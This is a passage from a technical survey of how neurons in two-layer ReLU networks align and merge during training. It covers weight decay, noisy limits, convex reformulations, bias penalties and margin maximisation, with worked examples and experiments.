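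A cone can contain both a direction with G = λ and one with G = −λ only if both lie on its boundary. An interior direction with G = λ must point along D, because otherwise a small turn would raise G above λ. A direction with G = −λ would then have to point the opposite way. That opposite direction is inactive on every data point where the first is active, so it belongs to a different cone.

The bound follows from counting cones. In the cone where a neuron is off at every training point, G is zero, so neither that cone nor its boundary contains a direction. This leaves 2P − 1 cones. If a direction lies in the interior of a cone, no other direction lies in that cone or on its boundary. A direction on a face borders at least two cones, and each cone has at most two such directions on its boundary, so there are at most as many of these directions as cones without an interior direction.

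For one-dimensional inputs, Shevchenko and colleagues worked with a quadratic function of the kink's position. The set where it is negative is one interval or two rays, but the corresponding sets in higher-dimensional input space can have complicated shapes. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by working in weight space, where Q is negative on a double cone around D.

### No redundant directions

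The same argument applies to faces of the data arrangement, since G is linear on each of them. It leads to a theorem about activation patterns, which here include zeros:

1. No two directions have the same activation pattern, and neither pattern can be obtained from the other by setting some of its signs to zero.
2. Every direction is on at one or more training points.
3. From any pattern without zeros, setting signs to zero (or changing nothing) can produce at most two of the learned patterns. If it produces two, both contain zeros.

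For the training inputs −1, 0 and 1, a network can't keep both neurons with the pattern − 0 + and neurons with the pattern − + +, because setting the middle sign of the second pattern to zero gives the first. It may keep both neurons with the pattern − − + and neurons with the pattern − + +, whose boundaries lie in different gaps between the inputs.

The layout of kinks on a line is a special case. Neurons with a boundary in a given gap rise either to the right or to the left, and each kind has its own cone. Each cone has either one direction inside it, which gives a kink strictly within the gap, or up to two on its edges, which give kinks at the training inputs. Three different kinks therefore require one cone with a direction inside it and one with two directions on its edges. Outside the range of the training inputs, neurons are on at every training point or at none, so there is only one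 live cone. At most one kink can lie strictly outside the range, and if there is one, the outermost inputs have no kinks from the same cone.

### The V with noise and weight decay

The conditions on G are simple enough to solve by hand for the three-point V, with inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Without noise, a small initialisation left the network at the flat line 0.7. With weight decay, a flat line would settle slightly lower, at 0.7 − λ, where G = λ in the direction (0, 1). The errors would then be 0.3 + λ, −0.6 + λ and 0.3 + λ. In the direction (1, 0), where a neuron is on only at the input 0.9, this gives

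G = (0.3 + λ)·0.9/3 = 0.09 + 0.3λ

which exceeds λ whenever λ is below about 0.129. For weaker weight decay than that, the flat line can't be the long-run state.

The conditions hold instead for neurons in the three directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which together compute

f(x) = 0.1 + 3.67λ + (1 − 7.78λ)|x|

With λ = 0.01, the function is about 0.14 at the middle input and 0.97 at the outer ones, close to the labels. The activation patterns are − 0 +, + 0 − and + + +, and none of them can be obtained from another by setting signs to zero. The general bound for three points on a line is five directions.

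Noise supplies the neurons in the two outer directions that early alignment had removed. The theory doesn't determine how long this takes.

### Two symmetric points

For general data the errors are unknown, so the theorem can't locate the directions. Liang and colleagues do this for two inputs x₁ and −x₁ whose labels have the same absolute value. On a line, let the inputs be −c and c, with c > 0:

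| Labels | Inputs closer to the origin than 1 | Inputs further away than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| equal | no kinks | no kinks except possibly at −1/c and 1/c |
| opposite | no kinks except possibly at −c and c, the training inputs | no kinks except possibly at −1/c and 1/c |

In higher dimensions, the kinks are hyperplanes perpendicular to x₁, at the same distances from the origin.

The value 1 comes from the constant coordinate. The extended data points (c, 1) and (−c, 1) have dot product 1 − c², so the angle between them is obtuse when c > 1. The vector (c, 1) then lies in the cone where a neuron is on at c and off at −c. A neuron pointing in this direction computes a multiple of max(0, cx + 1), which has its kink at x = −1/c.

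When the labels are equal, kinks appear only if the angle between the extended points is greater than 120°, not merely obtuse. Let e be the common error. In the cone where a neuron is on at both points, |D| is |e|, and in the cones where it is on at only one point, |D| is |e|√(c² + 1)/2. Neurons can balance weight decay only in the cones where D is longest. D is longer in the cones where a neuron is on at only one point when c is greater than √3, which is when the angle is greater than 120°. Below 120°, the network is constant. At exactly 120°, D has the same length in all three cones, as it did in the earlier example with three groups of neurons.

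Shevchenko and colleagues had already used the points (−10, 2) and (10, 2) to show that kinks can occur between training inputs. A straight line through both points has the value 2 at the input 0, where a neuron's output depends only on its output weight and bias. If the network is written as an ordinary sum of neurons, producing that value requires a penalty of at least 2, where the penalty is half the sum of squared weights. The function |x|/5 also fits both points, with a penalty of only 0.4. The exact result puts the kinks at −0.1 and 0.1, with a flat piece between them, and lowers the penalty to about 0.398.

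This comparison depends on the penalty on biases. Without it, a constant function would incur no penalty, because a neuron could have a large bias and a tiny output weight. Shevchenko and colleagues suggest this penalty as one reason why kinks need not lie at training points in their analysis, although they do in several others.

### How close a real run comes to these limits

The theorems first take the width to infinity and the step size to zero, then the training time to infinity, and finally the noise to zero. Shevchenko and colleagues point out that some of these limits can't be exchanged. The theorems therefore don't cover a network of fixed width trained without noise, however long it trains.

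The known bound on the difference between a finite network and its mean-field limit grows exponentially with training time t. For small enough steps, the bound is roughly e^(Ct)/√m for m neurons and a constant C, so each additional unit of time multiplies the required width by e^(2C). The required time may also be very long, because neurons have to cross regions where they raise the loss. In bad cases, the time this takes grows exponentially in 1/T, where T is the noise temperature. Neither theorem gives a usable estimate of how wide a network must be or how long it must train.

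When T is zero, the free energy is no longer strictly convex, so more than one distribution may minimise it. Nobody has proved that the long-run states approach a single limit as the noise vanishes. Liang and colleagues prove that every sequence of temperatures going to zero has a subsequence along which the functions converge, and their piecewise linear theorem applies to every such limit.

The theorem about directions also assumes that the distributions over neurons converge, in a sense strong enough to control the average squared weight. Without this assumption, the limiting function could depend on neurons that are missing from the limiting distribution. For example, if a fraction 1/k of the neurons have |a| = |w| = √k, their share goes to zero as k grows, but their total contribution to the output stays the same.

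Weight decay must also stay positive for the theorem about directions, whereas the one-input theorem allows it to vanish slowly. Its strength doesn't affect the bound on the number of directions, but it limits how steep the function can be. The slope is at most

2(d + 2) + (2/λ)·(mean squared label)

Standard arguments can derive a guarantee about predictions on new data from this bound, but not from the bound on the number of directions, because that bound grows with the size of the training set.

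Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine points in the plane for two million steps, with λ = 0.01. Apart from neurons that had shrunk almost to zero, the weight vectors formed a few groups, and those within a group differed in direction by at most about 0.045°. However, the run used no noise and its starting weights were only about 0.001, so alignment from small initialisation could account for much of the grouping. Runs with added noise produced smoother functions at higher temperatures and sharper kinks at lower ones, as the theory predicts.

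### Merging after the data are fitted

Weight decay can also bring neurons together without noise and from large starting weights, as it did in the 100-neuron run by Boursier and colleagues. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues analyzed this process for inputs on a line, dividing training into three stages.

In the first stage, the network fits the data in the lazy regime, with its neurons still pointing in all directions. It doesn't fit them exactly, because weight decay keeps pulling its outputs towards zero. The remaining errors settle near

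y − f = λ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where y and f are the lists of labels and outputs, I is the identity matrix and K is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In a wide network K is large at first, so the errors are small. They still define an alignment function.

During the second stage, the weights shrink. K depends on the squares of the weights, so it falls roughly like exp(−2λt), and the errors grow at the corresponding rate. G therefore grows but keeps nearly the same shape. Neurons barely turn at first, but the pull towards the extremal vectors increases until it can balance weight decay. For neurons with |a| = |w|, this balance is |G(u)| = λ, as in the noisy limit, with the loss scaled as above.

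The sizes of the neurons then change little, and the third stage begins. The extremal vectors drift slowly because the errors are still changing. If a group of neurons starts close enough to an extremal vector and the drift is slow enough, the neurons follow that vector and the angles between the neurons shrink exponentially. The rate is proportional to |G| at the extremal vector, so the neurons merge more slowly when weight decay is weaker.

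In the paper's main experiment, a network of 200 neurons was trained on four points from a target function with two kinks. The training error was lowest after 447 passes through the data. By about 16,000 passes, the neurons' sizes had nearly settled, but their directions were still spread out. By 80,000 passes, the directions had formed tight groups. The error on new inputs fell long after the network had fitted the training data, a pattern known as grokking.

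The three-stage analysis describes how training proceeds over time, which the noisy theorems don't, but it assumes much of what a complete proof would have to establish. The result on merging requires |a| = |w| exactly, a group of neurons already near a suitable extremal vector, and activation patterns that no longer change. Xu and colleagues don't prove that training from random weights reaches such a state. The result also covers only extremal vectors inside cones, whereas two of the three directions in the exact solution for the V lie on faces.

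Without noise, a neuron that starts dead never recovers, because weight decay shrinks it without changing its direction. The neurons that survive need not match the target's directions. In experiments with other targets, the trained networks had more directions than the targets did.

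## What the optimal network looks like, and whether training reaches it

In the noisy limit, |G(u)| is at most λ in every direction u and equals λ wherever neurons remain. The same condition identifies the network with the lowest penalised loss, however it is found. Several papers study this optimal network by rewriting the training problem as a convex one, which has no bad local minima, but they leave open whether gradient descent reaches it.

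### One block of weights per activation pattern

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, start from the square loss with weight decay:

½ Σ_k (f(x_k) − y_k)² + ½λ Σ_j (a_j² + |w_j|²)

This objective is not convex in the weights, because a_j multiplies w_j and the ReLU has a kink. Combining each neuron's weights into one vector v = |a|w removes the product. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged, and the penalty is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals λ|v|. The neuron then contributes max(0, v·x) or −max(0, v·x), depending on the sign of a.

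Within one activation cone, the neuron's output is linear in v, because it equals v·x_k at the points where the neuron is on and zero at the others. If two neurons in the same cone have output weights of the same sign, one neuron with the vector v₁ + v₂ can replace them. This vector lies in the same cone, so the new neuron reproduces their combined output on the training points. The replacement does not increase the total norm, because |v₁ + v₂| ≤ |v₁| + |v₂|.

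Each cone therefore needs at most one neuron of each sign. The convex program has a pair of vectors for each cone i, p_i for a positive output weight and q_i for a negative one. Both must stay in their cone, and the program minimises

½ Σ_k (Σ_i s_ik (p_i − q_i)·x_k − y_k)² + λ Σ_i (|p_i| + |q_i|)

where s_ik is 1 if neurons in cone i are on at x_k and 0 otherwise. Pilanci and Ergen prove that this minimum equals that of the original problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 neurons always suffice. They use convex duality instead of the merging argument. Wang and Lacotte (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, avoid duality and show how to construct every optimal network from the program's solutions.

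The number of activation patterns is at most

2 Σ C(n − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to r − 1

where r is the number of dimensions that the data span. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, this is about 5 × 10²¹. For fixed r, the time needed to solve the program is polynomial in n. It is exponential in r, and Pilanci and Ergen point out that no algorithm can avoid this unless P = NP.

### Why most blocks are zero

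The penalty adds up the lengths of the vectors, not their squares. Statisticians call this a group lasso and use it because it sets whole blocks of variables to exactly zero.

Suppose a block is zero and we give it a small length t in the direction u. The penalty rises by λt, and to first order the error term falls by at most t|G(u)|, where G is the alignment function computed from the current errors. So the block should stay at zero unless |G(u)| exceeds λ somewhere in its cone. If the penalty used squared lengths, it would rise only in proportion to t², and almost every block would become nonzero.

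Because the program is convex, the condition on |G| is sufficient for a global optimum as well as necessary. We can therefore check whether a trained network is optimal by testing the condition on each cone. Wang and Lacotte give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a network is optimal.

The optimal network can be much simpler than the architecture allows. Wang and colleagues added a linear term with its own weight penalty to the network and used a linear function to generate noiseless labels. With Gaussian inputs and n > 2d, the optimal network is exactly that linear function with high probability, however many neurons are available. When n is below 2d, the inputs probably all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, so a single neuron can be active on all of them. For some targets, such a neuron fits the data with the same weight penalty as the linear term but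 gives different predictions on other inputs. Ordinary linear regression needs only n ≥ d to recover the target.

### Neurons perpendicular to data points

Pilanci describes the optimal directions explicitly, but the exact result is for networks without biases and with a different penalty. That penalty uses the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, instead of the length |w|.

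In the plane, the weight vectors with ℓ1 norm at most 1 form a diamond. The part of the diamond inside an activation cone is a polygon, and G is linear on the cone, so it is largest at a corner of this polygon. Each corner lies on a coordinate axis or on an edge of the cone, where w is perpendicular to a data point. With the usual ℓ2 penalty, the diamond becomes a disc, and G can be largest in any direction inside the cone.

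In d dimensions, the theorem gives an optimal network in which each neuron is perpendicular to d − 1 vectors, each a data point or a coordinate direction. In three dimensions, the neuron is the cross product of two such vectors. Geometric algebra generalizes this product to higher dimensions.

A small example has the inputs x₁ = (2, −1) and x₂ = (2, 1), no biases, and a penalty so weak that the network fits the labels exactly.

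| Labels of x₁ and x₂ | Optimal directions, usual penalty | Optimal directions, ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | (1, −2) and (1, 2) | (1, −2) and (1, 2) |
| 1 and 0.8 | (0.45, −0.1) | (0.45, −0.1) alone, or (1, 0) and (1, −2) together |

With opposite labels, each neuron's boundary passes through the other neuron's data point under both penalties. With labels 1 and 0.8, the usual penalty has a unique optimum, a single neuron whose boundary passes through neither point. The ℓ1 penalty is 0.55 both for that neuron and for a pair with one neuron on a coordinate axis and one perpendicular to x₂. Pilanci's theorem guarantees that an optimum like the pair exists, but it doesn't rule out others.

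For the usual penalty in two or more dimensions, Pilanci proves only that neurons perpendicular to data points can come close to the optimum. Let ε be the largest distance between two unit vectors in the same cone. If ε is below 1, the best network with perpendicular neurons has a penalised loss at most 1/(1 − ε) times the minimum. In the example, one cone is 127° wide, so ε is above 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Fitting the labels 1 and 0.8 with perpendicular neurons would need a penalty of 1.01, compared with 0.46 for the single neuron.

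For Gaussian inputs, ε is at most of order (d/n)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, this bound falls to 0.1 at 10,000 data points per dimension. But in cones that narrow, every weight vector is close to one that is perpendicular to d − 1 data points, so the approximate theorem is weak evidence that optimal neurons favour those directions.

The version with biases does not penalize them. Each boundary then passes through d data points (two in the plane), so the input weights are perpendicular to the differences between those points. For inputs on a line, the result is exact even with the usual penalty, meaning that some optimal network has kinks only at training inputs.

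### How a penalty on biases moves the kinks

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion for inputs on a line. In their theory the optimal network is unique, and its kinks often lie between training inputs. The difference comes from the biases.

A neuron a·max(0, ux + b) has its kink at p = −b/u, where the slope changes by |au|. If the penalty ignores b, the neuron costs |au| wherever the kink is. If the penalty includes b, the cost is

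|a|√(u² + b²) = |au|√(1 + p²)

so kinks are cheaper near the origin.

Suppose the inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the labels are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the network has an unpenalized linear term, as in Boursier and Flammarion. Joining the points with straight segments gives a function with kinks at −1 and 1, where the slope changes by 1 each time. A second function that fits the data extends the outer segments until they meet at 0, where the slope changes by 2. If biases are not penalized, the total penalty is 2 for both functions and for infinitely many others in between, including smooth curves. If biases are penalized, the total is 2.83 for the first function and still 2 for the second. The second is then the only optimum, and its kink is at 0, where there is no data point.

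The difference between the two costs depends on where the data lie. If we move all four inputs ten units to the right, the costs become 20.101 and 20.100. The optimum is still unique, but the difference is so small that it might not affect training.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that for any data with one-dimensional inputs, the optimal function is unique and has at most n − 1 kinks, where n is the number of data points. It also has the fewest kinks of any function that fits the data, as long as no six consecutive points lie on a convex or concave stretch. Counterexamples show that it can have more kinks than necessary when this condition fails.

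*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split in classification, where the network must output at least 1 at positive points and at most −1 at negative ones. The result assumes at least three label switches along the line and a mild condition on where the origin lies. At each label switch, every optimal function equals exactly 1 at the adjacent positive point and exactly −1 at the adjacent negative point. Between two switches, an optimal function may have many kinks if biases are not penalized, but has exactly one if they are. The lines through the neighbouring switches determine where this kink lies. It falls on a training input if there is only one input between the switches, and otherwise only by coincidence.

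Pilanci's theorem is compatible with these results. For inputs on a line, a network with kinks at the data is one of many optima when biases are unpenalized, and is usually not optimal when they are penalized. *From Complexity to Clarity* acknowledges that optimal networks can also have kinks elsewhere.

The result also depends on the size of the starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion trained 200 neurons with weight decay of 0.001. With a penalty on biases, the network learned a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without it, the neurons' kinks were scattered and the function had a clear extra kink. From small starting weights, both versions gave few kinks. They attribute this to an implicit penalty on biases, because gradient descent updates biases in the same way as other weights. Early alignment could also explain it, since it collects neurons at extremal vectors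 before weight decay has much effect. Those vectors can lie inside cones or on faces, so small starting weights alone don't determine whether boundaries pass through data.

### Margin maximisation late in training

Classification can produce a similar preference for small weights without any weight decay. Let θ stand for all the weights of the network. Doubling them multiplies the output of a two-layer network by four but doesn't change any predicted label. The normalised margin therefore divides the smallest value of y_k f(x_k) by |θ|². Making this margin as large as possible is equivalent to the problem

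minimise ½|θ|² subject to y_k f(x_k) ≥ 1 at every training point

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) relates gradient flow to this problem for the exponential loss L = Σ exp(−y_k f(x_k)) and similar losses, including the logistic loss. Once L is below 1, the network classifies every training point correctly. From then on, L goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed margin, ln(1/L)/|θ|², never decreases. Any limit point of θ/|θ| is the direction of a stationary point (KKT point) of the margin problem, where the first-order conditions for an optimum hold.

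The proof separates the growth of θ from the change in its direction. The smoothed margin rises, relative to the logarithm of |θ|, at a rate at least proportional to the square of the speed at which θ's direction changes. The margin is bounded, so the direction can't keep changing quickly. There must be arbitrarily late times when it hardly changes, and at those times θ nearly satisfies the first-order conditions.

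This argument alone does not rule out the direction circling forever, and Lyu and Li describe a smooth function for which it does. For networks built from common layers such as ReLU layers, Ji and Telgarsky prove in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the path of θ/|θ| has finite length, so the direction converges. Neither theorem requires a wide network or small starting weights.

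Convergence can be very slow. For a two-layer network, the parameter norm |θ| grows like √(ln t), so its value at time t doubles only by about time t⁴.

If the bias is a coordinate of the weight vector, |θ|² includes it, so the margin problem penalises biases. In one dimension, the optimum therefore has one kink between label switches.

### Stationary points that are not optimal

The first-order conditions constrain only the neurons that are still active. They include a number μ_k ≥ 0 for each training point, which is zero unless the point has the smallest margin. If μ_k y_k replaces the errors in G, every active neuron at a stationary point lies at a critical direction of G with |G(u)| = 1. A global optimum also needs |G(u)| ≤ 1 in every direction without a neuron.

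In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) give an example with two neurons and the points (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. One neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active at both points, and the other is dead. Gradient flow turns the live neuron towards (0, 1) and reaches zero loss in the limit. Scaled to margin 1, this network has |θ|² = 8, but a network with one neuron along each data point achieves the same margin with |θ|² = 3.88.

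At the stationary point both μ_k are 2, so G is 2.06 in the direction of either data point. The dead neuron could reduce the total norm by pointing in either direction, even with tiny weights, so the stationary point isn't even a local optimum. As the angle between the points approaches 180°, the ratio between the two norms grows without limit.

This failure depends on an unlikely initialization. If directions and signs are uniformly random, two neurons satisfy the conditions for it about 0.6% of the time. In a wide network, some neurons would almost certainly be active at exactly one of the points.

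Vardi and colleagues also prove that the limit is a local optimum if no neuron's boundary passes through a training point and no neuron has shrunk to zero relative to the others. Small changes then leave every neuron in its cone, where the problem is convex in the vectors v. The guarantee doesn't cover the neurons that Pilanci's theorem describes, which lie on faces of the data arrangement.

For inputs on a line, Drabik and colleagues prove that adding a linear skip connection without a penalty makes every stationary point of the margin problem a global optimum, under their conditions on the data. Reversing a neuron changes the function only by a linear term, which the skip connection can absorb. This adds ways to lower the norm by changing a neuron, so fewer points are stationary. Without the skip connection, the problem with inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and alternating labels has stationary points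 with objective values 11 and 7, while the minimum is 6. That example doesn't penalize biases, but the paper constructs a similar one that does.

Ji and Telgarsky prove that networks with squared ReLUs reach a nearly optimal margin if, late in training, there are still neurons of both signs close to every direction. When training starts from small weights, early alignment removes this coverage.

The proofs that gradient flow reaches an optimum rely on special data, such as orthogonal inputs (with a very wide network) or orthogonally separable classes. On other data, such as the datasets that Chistikov and colleagues found, training does not find the smallest weights.

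### Networks that stop short of the optimum

The convex program also describes many of the networks at which training gets stuck. Wang and Lacotte, and later Ergen and Pilanci in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023), relate stationary points of the penalised loss to a smaller program that keeps only some of the activation patterns. A stationary network with m neurons is optimal among networks restricted to m particular patterns.

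In the three-point V with weight decay, for example, the flat line is the best function that neurons active at all three points can produce, and early alignment has left no other neurons that could improve on it.

Ergen and Pilanci state the theorem for every Clarke stationary point (a point where the generalised gradient includes zero), which appears to be too broad. In the earlier example with equal labels at 0° and 120°, a neuron at 30° can satisfy the Clarke condition even though turning it to either side lowers the loss, so it isn't optimal in either neighbouring cone. The theorem holds for local minima, where no small turn lowers the loss.

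How much a network loses therefore depends on which patterns it retains. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, study random selections of patterns for Gaussian inputs, with n proportional to d. If the selection has at least order log n patterns, and at least as many as the optimal network uses, the lowest penalised loss it allows is at most the minimum multiplied by a constant times √(log 2n). For 1,000 points, the square root is about 2.8. In a test with 300 points in ten dimensions, about 30 random patterns out of roughly 10¹⁷ were enough to come close to the minimum.

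The bound also holds for networks trained by gradient methods, assuming that fewer than half of the neurons' initial patterns change during training and that the ones that change are a random selection, so the remaining patterns are still a random sample. Both assumptions are more plausible for large starting weights, because neurons that start small can cross many hyperplanes before the fit begins. The V is an extreme case in which only one useful pattern is left, so the bound does not apply there.

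## Simulations and experiments with real data

Most of the theorems describe a limit, such as starting weights that shrink to zero, infinitely small steps or an infinitely wide network. Experiments show how well the results hold for ordinary starting weights, step sizes and widths. When the inputs have only one or two dimensions, researchers can plot every neuron and compare its direction with a prediction. With images or text, they usually measure only how similar the weight vectors are to each other, which doesn't show which data led neurons to share a direction.

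### Small networks on a line

Maennel and colleagues trained a 200-neuron network on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each run started from the same random weights multiplied by a different factor λ, so the runs differed only in the scale of their initial weights. The learned function changed gradually as λ fell from 0.8 to 0.2. At 0.1 and below, its pieces looked straight.

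Runs with 50 neurons on five points and 100 neurons on ten points show how the straight pieces arise. The kinks first gathered at a few of the training inputs while the loss stayed almost constant, and then the loss fell. When the training points came from a function with five straight pieces, the kinks gathered at that function's turning points, and the number of directions depended on the target, not on the number of training points.

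Some neurons with very small weights still pointed in scattered directions at the end of training. A few of these may have been dead. Others may not have aligned before the network fit the data, after which the remaining error was too small to turn them much.

The step size of 0.1 is far from infinitely small, so a neuron held on a face of the data arrangement zigzags across it. If |a| = |w|, each step turns the neuron by up to about 0.1·|D| radians (about 6° for |D| = 1), however short its weight vector is. The zigzag fades as the errors shrink, so it blurs the early directions more than the final ones.

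The four-point problem that Xu and colleagues used to study weight decay allows a closer comparison with theory. Its inputs are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and its labels are 2/15, 0, 0 and 2/15. They trained 200 neurons in three ways:

- With a starting standard deviation of 0.12 and no weight decay, the network fitted the data within a few hundred steps, and its neurons never merged.
- With the same start and weight decay (the run described earlier), its neurons formed two dominant groups long after the fit.
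- With a starting standard deviation of 0.005 and no weight decay, it fitted more slowly and also ended with two dominant groups.

Early alignment can't have produced the final directions in the third run. Only the two outer points have nonzero labels, so only they enter G at first. In the limit of small weights, every live neuron with a positive output weight turns towards (0, 1), (1, 1) or (−1, 1), and a neuron pointing in any of these directions is on at both middle inputs. But two groups can fit these labels exactly only if each is off at both middle inputs. A neuron near (1, 1) therefore has to turn by at least another 63° once the network's output has grown. A plot of the final weights alone would show tight groups but not this later turn.

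### Training one neuron at a time

Maennel and colleagues also used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to test their idea that a network grows one neuron at a time. They started from a network with small random weights, briefly trained each unused neuron together with the neurons already chosen, and kept the one that gave the lowest loss. They then trained all the chosen neurons for longer, and repeated the selection and training until the training loss was very small.

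The experiments compared training a growing network with ordinary gradient descent on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images. The two methods reached similar test accuracy with many images, but gradient descent was clearly better with few. The growing network used very few neurons compared with the number of images.

Averaging several grown networks brought the accuracy closer to that of ordinary training. Maennel and colleagues suggest that a wide network started from ordinary weights behaves partly like such an average. The evidence is indirect, because networks with the same test accuracy can have dissimilar neurons, and Maennel and colleagues did not examine the directions of the neurons in the ordinary network.

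### How starting scale and width interact

Whether weights count as small depends on the network's width, since the outputs of many neurons with small weights can add up to a large output. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, described two regimes for networks with one input. The lazy regime gives smooth curves, and the other favours straight segments joined at kinks that cluster at the training points. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, mapped where each regime begins.

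Their map has two coordinates, γ and γ′. At the start of training, a typical neuron in a network of width m contributes about m^(−γ) to the output, and its output weight is about m^(−γ′) times as large as each of its input weights. A larger γ therefore means a smaller initial contribution from each neuron, and a positive γ′ means that output weights start smaller than input weights.

The boundary comes from comparing the network's output with the labels, which have size about 1. If no weight changes much, m neurons can produce an output of about m·m^(−γ), which is large enough only if γ is at most 1. If the output weights start smaller than the input weights, they can first grow to the same size while the neurons' directions hardly move, which raises the reachable output to about m^(1−γ+γ′). The weight vectors can therefore stay almost still if γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, and otherwise they have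 to change a lot.

Common starting rules lie on different parts of the map. The table assumes one output and a fixed number of inputs.

| Starting rule | γ | γ′ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, He | ½ | ½ | lazy |
| Neural tangent kernel scaling | ½ | 0 | lazy |
| Xavier | 1 | 0 | on the boundary |
| Mean-field scaling | 1 | 0 | on the boundary |

The exponents describe how a rule behaves as the width grows, so a single network has no exact place on the map. Suppose all weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, so each neuron contributes about 10⁻⁴. This corresponds to γ = 2 at a width of 100, well inside the merging region, to γ = 1 at a width of 10,000, and to γ = 2/3 at a width of a million, which is in the lazy region. Widening a network while keeping the same standard deviation can therefore stop its neurons from merging.

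Luo and colleagues tested the boundary using four data points on a line. They trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons and measured how far the weight vectors moved relative to their starting length. This ratio fell with width on one side of the boundary and rose on the other, and the change occurred close to the predicted lines.

They then looked at the directions in networks of up to a million neurons. As the width increased, the groups became tighter in the merging region, while the amount of grouping on the boundary stayed about the same. With 1,000 neurons and γ′ = 0, the learned curve was jagged at γ = 0.5, smooth at γ = 1 and made of nearly straight segments at γ = 1.75. The jagged curve differs from the smooth ones Williams and colleagues found in the lazy regime, so laziness alone does not determine the shape of the function.

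The theorems behind the map cover how much the weight vectors move, not whether they merge, so the evidence for merging is experimental. They prove that the relative change in the weight vectors tends to zero on the lazy side and to infinity on the other. A large relative change doesn't imply merging, because it can result from tiny weights growing. The second theorem also assumes that training reaches a small loss, which the three-point V shows is not guaranteed.

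The map for MNIST looked similar, with the digit (0 to 9) used as a single numerical label. The weight vectors have 784 dimensions, so Luo and colleagues projected each vector's direction onto one fixed reference direction. If neurons share a few directions, their projections form a few clusters, and such clusters appeared in the merging region. But a random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a projection of only about 0.04, so scattered neurons also form a tight cluster around zero. Only clusters away from zero are evidence of merging, and even these could contain neurons with quite different directions.

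### Other activation functions and dropout

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, collect experiments on many kinds of network. In one, a network of 100 ReLU neurons, with starting weights that have a standard deviation of 0.0001, is trained to fit a function with four kinks. The neurons first gather in a few directions, and the number of directions then rises during training. The overview describes such a rise as typical, but this can only apply to small starting weights, because in the runs with large starting weights and weight decay, the neurons began scattered and ended in a few groups.

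They trained networks of several widths 50 times each on the same target. Networks of different widths tended to pause at similar losses, because every stationary point of a narrow network reappears in all wider ones, with the extra neurons already merged. If we split one neuron into two with the same weight vector, and their output weights add up to the original one, the wider network computes the same function, and a gradient that was zero stays zero. The wider networks spent more time at low losses, perhaps because splitting a neuron can add directions in which the loss falls.

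Neurons also merge when the activation function is smooth, but for a different reason. Near zero, tanh z is almost equal to z, so for tiny neurons the alignment function becomes

G(w) ≈ w·Σ_k y_k x_k

If the activation function is tanh, there are no activation cones, and the only extremal directions are the label-weighted sum of all the data points and its opposite. If the activation function is z·tanh z, which is close to z² near zero, G is quadratic and has one pair of opposite maxima and usually one pair of opposite minima. The experiments in the overview agree with this, finding one pair of directions for tanh and two for z·tanh z.

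More generally, if the activation function behaves like z^p near zero, experiments suggest that the neurons' weight vectors point in at most 2p directions early in training. Proofs cover p = 1, and any p when the input is one-dimensional. ReLU has no such limit, because shrinking a weight vector doesn't change the points at which the neuron is on. So observing that neurons merge in a tanh network doesn't test whether the arrangement of the data guides them.

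Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, can also cause merging. In networks with 1,000 tanh neurons per hidden layer, dropout made neurons merge when the starting weights were of ordinary size, and training reached a low loss sooner than with small starting weights. The intuitive explanation is that the remaining neurons have to make up for the missing ones, which is easier if several neurons do the same job.

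### Images and transformers

The overview by Xu and colleagues extends the measurements to deeper networks, using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. One network, trained on MNIST, had one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image. The layer had 32 filters with nine weights each. When the network classified every training image correctly, the filters mostly pointed in two opposite directions, and the test accuracy was 97.62%.

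The calculation for tanh predicts two opposite directions, and this network used tanh. But the experiment used the optimiser Adam, which differs from gradient flow by rescaling the step for each weight separately, so tiny weights no longer change slowly. An early step can be nearly as large as the learning rate, here 0.0002. The starting weights were about 10⁻⁸, so one step can replace a filter's original direction. The rescaling also changes the direction of the step, so the filters needn't follow D.

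ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier with 18 layers. In a version trained on the large ImageNet collection, the filters of the last convolutional layer formed groups with similar weights and similar outputs. The first layer showed no such clear grouping. This is the evidence closest to ordinary practice, but it comes only from a finished network, so we can't tell from it whether the groups formed before the loss fell, or whether small weights, weight decay or something else produced them.

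The early phase also seems to select neurons in deeper networks started from small weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes experiments by Kumar and Haupt in which the incoming and outgoing weights of many hidden neurons became zero early in training and stayed zero until the network reached its next saddle point.

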